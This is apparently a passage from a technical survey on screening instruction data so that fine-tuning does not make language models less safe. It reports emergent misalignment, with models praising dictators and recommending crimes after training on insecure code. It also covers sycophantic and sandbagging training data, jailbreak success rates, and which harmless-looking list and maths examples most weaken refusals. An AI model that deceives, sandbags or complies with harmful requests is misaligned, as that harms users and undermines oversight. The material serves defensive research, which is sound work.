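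- If the refusal mark has a higher probability than all the numbers together, the response counts as a refusal.
- Otherwise the score is the average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives "20" a probability of 0.5, "40" 0.3 and the refusal mark 0.2, the score is (0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 40) / 0.8 = 27.5.
- If the numbers and the refusal mark together have a probability below 0.25, the program sets the response aside as unreadable.

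How a refusal is scored depends on the rubric. Domingues and colleagues count refusals as good behaviour when testing for dangerous content, but exclude them when testing for false statements because there is no answer to compare with the facts.

Judges are likely to make more mistakes with long policies. Wu and colleagues argue that models follow a policy in their prompt less reliably as it becomes longer and more complex, and the same could be true of a judge. Checking one rule per prompt should help, though it requires more prompts.

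### Choosing requests where the policy makes a difference

Wu and colleagues also use the policy to choose which requests to train on. Their filter looks for harmful requests that a model answers badly by default and would answer differently if it had read the policy:

1. A strong model, such as GPT-5.4, reads the policy and generates requests that would violate it.
2. The model that they want to train answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt (y_P) and once without (y₀).
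3. A program measures how likely each response is under the model without the policy, and subtracts.
4. The filter ranks the requests by this difference and keeps the top k.

The score is:

s(x) = ℓ(y₀ | x) − ℓ(y_P | x)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of a response's tokens under the model without the policy. ℓ is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so the score also equals log PPL(y_P | x) − log PPL(y₀ | x).

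Suppose a model explains how to open the neighbour's lock when it isn't given the policy, and refuses when it is. If, without the policy, the explanation has a perplexity of 1.5 and the refusal has a perplexity of 12, the score is log 12 − log 1.5 = 2.08. If the model already refuses without the policy, the two responses will be similar, with perplexities of perhaps 1.5 and 2, and the score is only 0.29. Training on that request would teach the model little.

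Wu and colleagues then train the model, without the policy in its prompt, to match the token probabilities of a copy that has the policy. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. WildJailbreak and Fortress contain harmful requests designed to get past a model's safety training, and the attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model complies with. XSTest measures compliance with harmless requests that look dangerous.

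| Method | WildJailbreak, attack success | Fortress, attack success | XSTest, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.3% | 61.0% | 94.4% |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.3% | 43.2% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuning on safe responses | 13.7% | 17.8% | 81.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model that reads the policy | 13.2% | 16.4% | 82.0% |
| PolicyAlign, random requests | 25.9% | 28.0% | Similar to the filtered version |
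| PolicyAlign, filtered requests | 12.4% | 15.4% | 88.8% |

The filter roughly halved attack success compared with choosing the same number of requests at random. Without it, PolicyAlign would have done worse on both attack tests than ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence for the filter because both versions had the same training budget, but the comparison covers only one model.

The reward model that takes the policy as input is the closest thing here to a policy judge. It made the model much safer, but compliance with harmless requests fell by 12 points, so giving a scorer the policy does not by itself prevent over-refusal.

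The attack figures also depend on a guard model, Qwen3Guard, to flag unsafe responses. Any harmful response it missed counts as a successful defence.

A high score shows that the policy changed the response, which is not always an improvement. If a harmless request is among the candidates and the policy makes the model refuse it, the score will be high and training will reinforce the over-refusal. The filter can also miss the hardest cases, where the model complies with a harmful request even when given the policy, because the two responses are alike and the score is low. A developer could run a guard model on the responses first to catch both problems.

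### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on data with a narrow flaw can cause bad behaviour well beyond the subject of that data, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the responses contained security holes. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the responses did not warn them about it.

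The trained model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators and recommending crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that help explain the result. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The teaching examples contained nearly the same code as the original examples, so the likely cause is that the original examples imply the assistant harms users without telling them.

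A filter that checks examples one at a time would have trouble catching this. Each example is a routine programming request with working code, so a guard model that checks for violence or fraud has little to flag. A security scanner could find the vulnerabilities if it were set up to look for them, but it would also flag the teaching examples.

Removing most of the flawed examples may also not be enough. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, under 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22% when the researchers told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data. Even when only 5% of the mix was insecure code, the model still gave some misaligned answers under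 this prompt.

The same pattern appeared with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user was bored on a road trip.

The teaching version of the insecure code was not entirely safe either. GPT-4.1 trained on it showed significant misalignment when the test questions included cues from the training prompts.

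### When it appears, and when early stopping helps

Models differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the problem and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, they calculate the change as:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now always behaves badly. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest models. The near-zero result may come from the fine-tuning method rather than better safety training. The method adjusts only some of a model's components, and it missed many of the important ones in Qwen3.8 because of that model's unusual design.

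Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility to misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found that larger ones were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 once they included GPT-4o. The only two open models that became misaligned in both of their training runs had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. The two studies may be compatible, because the largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion.

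In smaller models the original result can disappear. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each version of the code and got misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time with the insecure version and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time with the teaching version. This is the opposite of the original order.

The subject of the data matters as well. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned.

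Stopping training early can sometimes prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, that copy had learned at least 90% of the task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, it came from step 8 of 40 and had learned 93% of the task. Early stopping never worked this well with medical advice, because misalignment appeared when the models had learned only about 39% of the task on average.

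Early stopping limits how far a flaw spreads but doesn't remove it, which is an obvious drawback for someone filtering instruction data. The "task" that the model retains is writing insecure code. The method also relies on tests to identify a safe copy, and results from Dubiński and colleagues show that ordinary questions can miss misalignment that appears when the context changes slightly.

### Forecasting misalignment from a dataset

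Chen and colleagues used a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions to test whether developers can find harmful patterns in a dataset before training on it. For each question, a forecaster estimates the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure, such as deception, more common.

The benchmark covers 17 models, 16 failure modes and 32 datasets:

- Ten datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one failure in one field, such as confident financial predictions with no mention of uncertainty. GPT-5 confirmed that each response had the flaw and that a safety reviewer would be unlikely to flag it.
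- Six contain checked, harmless questions and answers.
- Sixteen come from two public instruction datasets, with flawed examples making up 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

To find the right answers, the researchers trained models on the datasets and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, with one misaligned option per question. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often than before training, and by a larger margin than harmless training would explain.

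The test of the forecasters used the five most capable models and nine datasets that were not used to build the forecasting system. This gave 426 cases, and the failure emerged in 22% of them. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

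| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, predicting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.68 |
| Leading models, shown how weaker models turned out | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| An auditor combined with a simple statistical model | 0.80 |

The best system splits the work. An auditor, GPT-5 with tools for sampling and searching the data, reads about 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Another model uses the report to rate how coherently the data pushes towards each failure mode. A logistic regression then combines four signals:

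p = σ(−1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b)

As in the reward-model formula, σ is the logistic function. The signal α is how often the failure emerged in other training runs, γ is the rating for this failure mode, B is the dataset's highest rating for any failure mode, and b is how often the model chose the misaligned option before training. Each of these four signals is measured in standard deviations above or below its average.

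When all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If B and γ are both one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%. The weight on γ is unexpectedly negative, but γ and B are almost the same signal, and removing γ makes no real difference to the forecasts. The large weight on B fits emergent misalignment, because a dataset that pushes a model strongly towards one failure tends to cause several.

Part of the 0.80 comes from information about which failures are common. A version that uses only α and b, without the data, still scores 0.74. The data matters more when a developer compares several datasets to find the one most likely to cause a particular failure. Using it for that comparison raises AUROC from 0.70 to about 0.80. These figures are uncertain because there were only nine test datasets. When Chen and colleagues randomly divided the models and datasets in 200 other ways, the score ranged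 from 0.71 to 0.90.

### Filtering with the forecasts

A forecast applies to a whole dataset, so the researchers added a step to pick out individual examples. The system forecasts which failures the data will cause. A classifier then checks each example against that forecast and the reasoning behind it, and removes those that show the predicted behaviour. The process repeats until no forecast is above its normal level.

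The first test of the classifier used a mixture with known labels: 500 harmless examples, 250 of sycophantic business advice, which flatters the user's bad ideas, and 250 of sandbagging, in which the assistant deliberately gives weak coding help. The forecasts raised the classifier's F1 from 0.66 to 0.75. Its recall on sandbagging rose from 2% to 21%, so it still missed about four in five of those examples. Sandbagging is hard to distinguish from an honest attempt when a judge sees only one answer.

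The more realistic test used 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public instruction dataset. All had passed OpenAI's content moderation, and the filter kept 756. In the main comparison, all four models tested chose misaligned options less often when trained on these 756 than when trained on all 1,000, though in one case a classifier without the forecasts did equally well.

Chen and colleagues also ran a random-removal control for some models, training on 756 conversations chosen at random. The table shows how much training increased the share of misaligned choices, in percentage points, averaged over 15 failure modes:

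| Model | All 1,000 | Filtered, 756 | Random, 756 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

The filter did better than random removal on two models but worse on GPT-4.1 in both runs. Random removal doubled the misalignment of one model and nearly halved that of another. Deleting conversations at random should not have such effects, so chance probably accounts for much of the variation. The improvements over no filtering are also very small, except on Qwen3.5-4B.

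The benefit is even less clear in open conversation. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one model holds long conversations with another and a judge rates how concerning the second model's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations per version, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance.

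UltraChat may have contained too little harmful material for filtering to have much effect. When Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment on the multiple-choice questions by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron-3 Super 120B.

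## Filtering out harmless-looking examples that weaken safety

Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, even when nothing in the data is harmful. Safety-degrading examples are those that contribute to this effect. Their text looks harmless, so filters that check only text rarely flag them. Researchers have therefore built effect-based filters, which use gradients or internal activations to estimate how an example would change the model. These filters often reduce the damage considerably, but a model fine-tuned on filtered ordinary data can still be much less safe than it was before.

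### What 100 harmless examples can do

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning previously safe models on everyday datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether some of these examples do more damage than others. They used keywords to remove openly harmful examples, then picked the 100 remaining examples whose gradients or activations were most similar to those of harmful training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on those 100 and gave it 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

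| Training data | Attack success, Alpaca | Attack success, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples selected by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples selected by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The rate was 0% before fine-tuning and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples, so the selected Alpaca examples weakened safety about as much as the harmful ones. The comparison with the whole dataset is less direct, because the model was trained on each selected example five times but on the full dataset only once.

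The selected examples also affected other models. With the 100 Alpaca examples selected by activations, attack success was 57% for Llama-3-8B and 49% for Gemma-7B, compared with 26% and 34% with random examples.

The size of the effect varies widely. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two similar models on 10,000 Alpaca examples and tested them on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests. Attack success rose from 11% to 62% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 13% to 24% for Llama 3 8B. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples from the cleaned version of Alpaca and found almost no harm. The model's answers to another set of harmful requests averaged 1.13 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. DirectHarm4 is a harder test because its creators chose topics on which fine-tuned models tend to fail.

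### Lists and mathematics

Many of the examples that He and colleagues selected were in list or maths format. When they ranked Alpaca examples by activations, the top examples were all lists. When they used gradients, the result depended on which harmful examples they used for comparison. With examples about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 were requests for lists, while with hate speech, 32 were questions about maths or unit conversion.

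The researchers then tested the formats directly by training on 100 random examples of each. List examples gave an attack success rate of 39% and maths examples gave 56%, compared with 13% for random examples of all kinds. When they put the responses of 100 random examples into list form, the rate rose from 13% to 56%. This is good evidence that format matters, because the subjects of the examples stayed the same.

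He and colleagues conjecture that this happens because the first few words of a response largely determine whether it is a refusal. A model that has learned to begin with "1." may also do so after a harmful request, where it would previously have begun with "I'm sorry, but".

Removing every list and maths problem would be a poor solution because a student model needs to learn both, and it may also be unnecessary. Using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers trained one model on the 100 examples with the highest gradient scores and another on the 100 with the lowest. The first model solved 21.0% of the test problems and the second solved 19.2%, but their attack success rates were 53% and 19%, respectively.

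### Why filters that read the text miss them

A list of birthday presents or a unit conversion is safe text, so a guard model should not flag it. Zhang and colleagues ranked the Dolly examples with Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, and trained Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 examples rated safest. Attack success on DirectHarm4 rose from 13% to 67%, compared with 37% after training on 1,000 random examples.

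Llama Guard's ranking was somewhat informative. Training on the 1,000 examples it ranked least safe produced an attack success rate of 83%. Dolly includes a few dubious examples, such as advice on faking a fever to skip school, and a guard model can find those. But a good score from Llama Guard did not mean that an example was safe to train on. Training on the 1,000 examples that DataShield ranked safest produced a rate of only 2%.

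### A model that recognises harm and complies anyway

Fine-tuning could weaken refusals in two ways: the model might stop recognising harmful requests, or it might recognise them and answer anyway. Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in the activations of Llama 3 8B, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it reads a text. They defined two directions:

- The harm direction is the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmless requests and at the end of harmful ones.
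- The compliance direction is the average difference between its activations for harmful answers and for refusals of the same requests.

In the middle layers, the harm and compliance directions were almost at right angles, which suggests that the model represents the two separately. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the activations for harmful requests moved clearly towards compliance but barely moved along the harm direction. Harmful and harmless requests were still easy to tell apart. The researchers conclude that the model can still recognise harmful requests but has become more compliant in general.

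Activations and behaviour changed together, but this correlation does not prove that one change caused the other. The explanation still fits the results on lists, because an example that teaches a student to start helping immediately could increase compliance whatever its subject.

### Scoring examples by gradients

A gradient shows, for every weight in a model, how the training loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. If a model takes one training step on an example z with learning rate η, its weights change from θ to θ′, and its loss on another example z′ falls by about:

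ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩

The angle brackets mean we multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add the results. If z′ is a harmful request with a harmful answer, a lower loss means the model has become more likely to give that answer. A large positive product therefore suggests that training on z would make the harmful answer more likely.

He and colleagues turn this into a score in four steps:

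1. They take ten harmful requests and pair each one with a harmful answer and with a safe one.
2. They compute the gradient for each pair, using only the first ten tokens of the answer. They scale the gradients to a standard length, because the method otherwise favours short texts. The averages for the harmful and safe answers are g_harm and g_safe.
3. They compute the gradient g(z) of each candidate example in the same way.
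4. They rank the candidates by this score:

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_harm = (0.9, 0.3) and g_safe = (0.1, 0.7). Three candidates would score as follows:

| Candidate | g(z) | Product with g_harm | Product with g_safe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 |

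Training on example A or example B would make harmful answers more likely by the same amount, but B would also make refusals much more likely, so a filter would remove A first.

The ranking worked only with the subtraction. Without it, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 53%, higher than the 47% for the 100 highest-ranked. With it, the rates were 4% for the lowest-ranked and 67% for the highest-ranked.

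The formula describes a single step at the start of training, so it may become less accurate as the weights change. Gradients also take more computation than activations, and each gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights.

### Scoring examples by activations

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, avoid gradients altogether. Their method, LARF, starts by finding the layer that has most influence on refusals:

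1. They collect harmless requests that the model tends to refuse, because small changes to the model easily alter these decisions.
2. They strengthen one layer by multiplying its weights by 1.1 or 1.2, weaken it by multiplying them by 0.9 or 0.8, and count the refusals each time.
3. They repeat this for the other layers, apart from the earliest ones, and choose the layer where the number of refusals changes most. In Llama 3 8B it was layer 13.

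LARF then takes the activations r at that layer for the last token of each training example. It compares them with the average activations for harmful answers, r_unsafe, and for refusals, r_safe:

score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe)

An example with similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.3, the difference between them. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 3.5% on HarmBench. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised it to 39%, and training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples reduced it to 0%.

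Filtering a whole dataset had a smaller effect. The researchers removed the 2,000 examples that LARF scored highest, out of 10,000, from datasets for coding, medicine and maths, and trained three models on each. Attack success on DirectHarm4 was between 0 and 6 percentage points lower than when they removed 2,000 examples at random. The models did about as well as before on the coding, medical and maths tasks.

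LARF scores the training response without considering how the model would have responded. DataShield compares the two. It first computes the compliance direction v from 100 harmful requests. It then scores each training example by how far the training response y′ lies from the model's own response y in that direction:

shift = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

Here h is the average of the activations over a response, and v has length 1. If v = (0.6, 0.8), h(y′) = (2, 3) and h(y) = (1, 1), the shift is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. Generating a response to every request would take too long, so the researchers replace h(y) with the activations at the last token of the request.

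DataShield also has a quicker way to choose the layer. Along the direction v, it measures the spread B between the averages for harmful answers and refusals, and the spread W within each group. It picks the layer with the highest B / (B + W), where the two kinds of response are easiest to separate.

Zhang and colleagues compared the filters by removing 20% of 10,000 examples with each one and training on the rest. The table shows attack success on DirectHarm4:

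| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All examples | Gradient score | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 52.0% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 17.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 34.8% | 26.8% |

The table leaves out Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on Dolly because several of their published figures are identical on all three safety tests, which suggests a copying error.

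DataShield did best in every row, but its lead over LARF was modest. With Dolly, Llama 3.1 was still more than four times as likely to comply as before fine-tuning. The experiment has no random-removal control, so some of the improvement may come from using less data, though probably not much. Another gradient filter removed the same number of Alpaca examples and reduced Llama 3.1's compliance rate only from 61.8% to 58.3%.

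The activation filters were also faster. Scoring 10,000 examples on one GPU took about 10 minutes with LARF, half an hour with DataShield and three and a half hours with the gradient score.

### Choosing a threshold by testing the student

A filter that always removes 20% of examples will remove too many from some datasets and too few from others. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores and the trained model's test results to decide how many to remove.

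Their score estimates how an example would affect the first word of the model's response to a harmful request. Refusals often begin with "I", as in "I can't", and compliant answers with "Sure". The measure of safety S is therefore the model's raw score for "I" minus its raw score for "Sure". For a training example x, the filter computes:

score(x) = ⟨g(∇L(x)), ∇S⟩

L is the training loss, and g is any adjustment the training algorithm makes to the gradient. Because training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, a positive score means S will fall. If the two gradients are (2, 1) and (3, −1), the score is 6 − 1 = 5, and one step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers S by about 0.05. One harmful request is enough to compute ∇S, because scores based on different requests were very similar.

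The full procedure is:

1. Train the model on all the data and test its safety. If it passes, keep everything.
2. If it fails, score every example. When the scores form a single bell curve, set the threshold two standard deviations above the mean.
3. When two overlapping bell curves fit the scores much better than one, set the threshold where the two groups meet.
4. Remove the examples above the threshold, retrain from the original model, and test both safety and usefulness.
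5. If the model is still unsafe, lower the threshold. If it has become less useful, raise it. Then repeat step 4.

Hu and colleagues tested filtering on 1,000 conversation summaries mixed with 100 examples from other sources. When those 100 examples were openly harmful, GradShield reduced attack success from 98% to 1%, and Llama Guard reduced it to 7%. When they were "identity shift" examples, which look harmless but change how the assistant behaves, GradShield reduced attack success from 75% to 1%, but Llama Guard reduced it only to 53%. The models summarised conversations about as well as they did without filtering.

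These mixtures suit the method because they combine two distinct kinds of data. In an ordinary dataset, the damage may be spread over many examples with slightly raised scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean removes only about 2% of the examples. That may be too few, although later rounds can lower the threshold. The filter also needs a safe model to start from. It stopped working when Hu and colleagues computed the scores with a model that had already been trained on harmful data.

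### Filtering 939,343 examples

These experiments used at most a few tens of thousands of examples. *Follow the Gradient*, from October 2026, describes a gradient filter called SimpleLoRIF that is fast enough for much larger datasets. The researchers applied it to Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset with 939,343 examples, and called the filtered version SafeTulu.

1. A small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, reads each example. The program computes gradients only for the last four of its transformer blocks (groups of layers), which avoids most of the work.
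2. For each layer in those blocks, it compresses the gradient to a grid of 32 × 32 numbers. It then approximates the grid with two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, so that it stores 64 numbers instead of 1,024.
3. It does the same for 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and groups them into clusters.
4. It scores each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster. The similarity of two examples is the sum of (u · u′)(v · v′) over the layers.
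5. It removes the 20% of examples with the highest scores, about 188,000.

Computing the gradients for Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight GPUs. The researchers chose four blocks after tests on maths data, where using six or eight improved accuracy very little.

They then fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu, on the full dataset, and on three versions of it with 20% removed. One version removed examples at random, one used the gradient score from He and colleagues, and one used a model judge, Qwen 3 8B, that rated the safety of each example from 0 to 5. They trained each model three times and tested it against GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request, and ActorBreaker, which works towards the request over a whole conversation.

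Attack success with GCG was:

| Model | Full data | Random removal | Model judge | He and colleagues | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model, and a filter based on one small model worked for three model families. The random-removal results show that training on less data does not explain the improvement in the three small models. For the 8B model, random removal alone produced nearly half of the improvement.

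ActorBreaker was harder to resist. SafeTulu reduced its success rate from 43.0% to 36.3% for Qwen, from 42.7% to 39.7% for the small Llama model, from 47.0% to 43.3% for Olmo and from 41.7% to 37.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. SafeTulu was again the best version for every model, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded.

The models became safer without refusing many more harmless requests. On ORBench, which measures such refusals, the rate went from 65.3% to 65.1% for Qwen, fell slightly for the Llama models and rose slightly for Olmo. The models also kept their capabilities. Scores on GSM8K went from 33.4% to 32.6% for the small Llama model and from 35.2% to 36.7% for Olmo. Qwen's score on MATH 500 rose from 26.3% to 32.7%, but random removal raised it to 31.2%, so little of the gain was due to the filter's choice of examples. Some tests could hardly have shown a loss. For example, the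 small models scored between 19% and 28% on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, which is close to what guessing would give.

### Was the comparison with other filters fair?

The judge's result depends heavily on how many examples it had to remove. The researchers tried other amounts with Llama 3.2 1B and measured attack success with GCG:

| Share removed | Model judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
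| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At 10%, the two filters' results were too close to tell apart because results varied by more than a point between training runs. The gradient filter's best result was still clearly better than the judge's best, but the gap was about 5 points, down from 9 at 20%.

The judge probably flagged fewer examples than the filter had to remove. It gave whole-number scores, and a random draw decided which tied examples to remove. The filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each of seven very different parts of Tulu 3, including maths, coding and tables. Rates this similar would be natural if nearly all of these examples had the same score. In that case, the judge had rated only about 5% of the dataset as less safe than the rest, and three quarters of the removals were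 random. A larger judge, or one with a rubric about effects on training, might have flagged more.

The SafeTulu comparison may also have used a weaker version of He and colleagues' method. It averaged over a large, varied set of unsafe responses. He and colleagues had used ten harmful examples from a single category because they suspected that averaging over many kinds of harm would blur the signal.

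The main result has other limits. Three of the four trained models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The researchers used one reference set of unsafe responses and tested only general safety, so they do not know whether the filter would reduce a specific fault such as sycophancy.

### What the filter removed

The gradient filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 that contain safety training. For example, it removed the short refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request" but kept a longer one that offered the user an alternative. Much of this safety data may have been redundant, since the models became safer anyway. But losing too much of it could be one reason attack success rose again when the filter removed 40% of the whole dataset.

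The researchers compared the words in removed and kept examples within each part of the dataset and found several patterns:

- In one maths collection, examples in which the model ran code and got an error message were 1.7 times as common among the removed examples as among the kept ones.
- Simple requests to "write a Python function" were also 1.7 times as common, while problems involving calculus were half as common.
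- The filter more often removed word problems that the response solved by plain arithmetic, and more often kept those that it solved with algebra.

The removed examples tended to have more direct answers, which may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. The researchers call these patterns only suggestive. Nobody has yet removed just the examples with error messages, for instance, and measured whether the student becomes safer.

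Findings differ on which features are risky. LARF and DataShield both gave their highest scores to examples with unusually long responses, but SimpleLoRIF removed clearly shorter examples in six of the eleven largest parts of Tulu 3. He and colleagues found maths examples especially damaging, but SimpleLoRIF removed only 8% of NuminaMath, one of Tulu 3's maths collections, compared with 20% of the whole dataset. A simple rule based on length or subject is therefore unlikely to replace these filters.

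### Tracing insecure code

The same researchers tested whether gradients can explain emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They collected harmful answers from each of two models that had become misaligned in this way. They then checked whether the gradients of these answers were closer to those of 6,000 insecure coding examples than to those of 6,000 secure ones.

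For a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Before the models had trained on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, so the signal was weak or absent when a developer would want to filter the data. This use of gradients looks more promising for identifying which examples caused a problem than for preventing it.

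### Answers to requests that the student would refuse

Wang and colleagues studied another way harmless data can weaken safety. Suppose a student model wrongly refuses a harmless request, and a training example answers it. Training on that example replaces a refusal with an answer, as training on harmful data does. The researchers asked whether this can lead the model to answer harmful requests too.

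Training weakened the student model's safety only when the model initially refused a large share of the training requests and the requests had no obvious surface feature that let it learn a narrow exception. In a dataset with such a feature, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 94% of the requests, and the attack success rate after training was 5%. In a dataset without one, it initially refused 91%, and the attack success rate after training was 69%.

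Another experiment kept the answers the same and varied how often the student initially refused. With refusal rates of 6%, 18%, 49% and 88%, the average harmfulness of its answers after training was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 on the scale from 1 to 5. Each result comes from one training run, but harmfulness rose with every increase in the refusal rate. In the researchers' main dataset, Llama Guard flagged none of the examples.

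The researchers prepared these datasets deliberately, so the results do not show how often ordinary data has the same effect. This effect is unlikely to explain the damage from lists and maths, because when Wang and colleagues tested 100 Alpaca examples chosen with the earlier selection method, the student initially refused only 2% of them.

Before fine-tuning, a developer could give the training requests to the student and flag those it refuses even though the training data includes an answer. However, the developer will have included many of these examples on purpose to reduce over-refusal, such as an answer to "How do I kill a frozen program on Linux?" DataShield may flag them too, because it gives high scores to responses that are more compliant than the student's own. Removing all the flagged examples could make the student more resistant to attacks but less useful to other users, so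 a developer should measure over-refusal along with attack success.

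## Traits that pass through clean text from generator or judge

A student model can acquire a trait from its teacher through data that neither mentions nor expresses the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Filters that examine only the examples can't detect it, so remedies have to address the models that wrote and scored the data. Experiments show the effect clearly when teacher and student start from the same weights, but it is less certain how much it matters in ordinary training.

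### Preferences passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave the first account of the effect. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes the main experiment:

1. Take a model such as GPT-4.1 nano and give it a trait through its system prompt, a standing instruction that it reads before every request. The prompt might begin "You love owls". This model is the teacher.
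2. Have the teacher continue 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that breaks the number format, which removed between 23% and 38% of them, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these answers, without the instruction about owls. This model is the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

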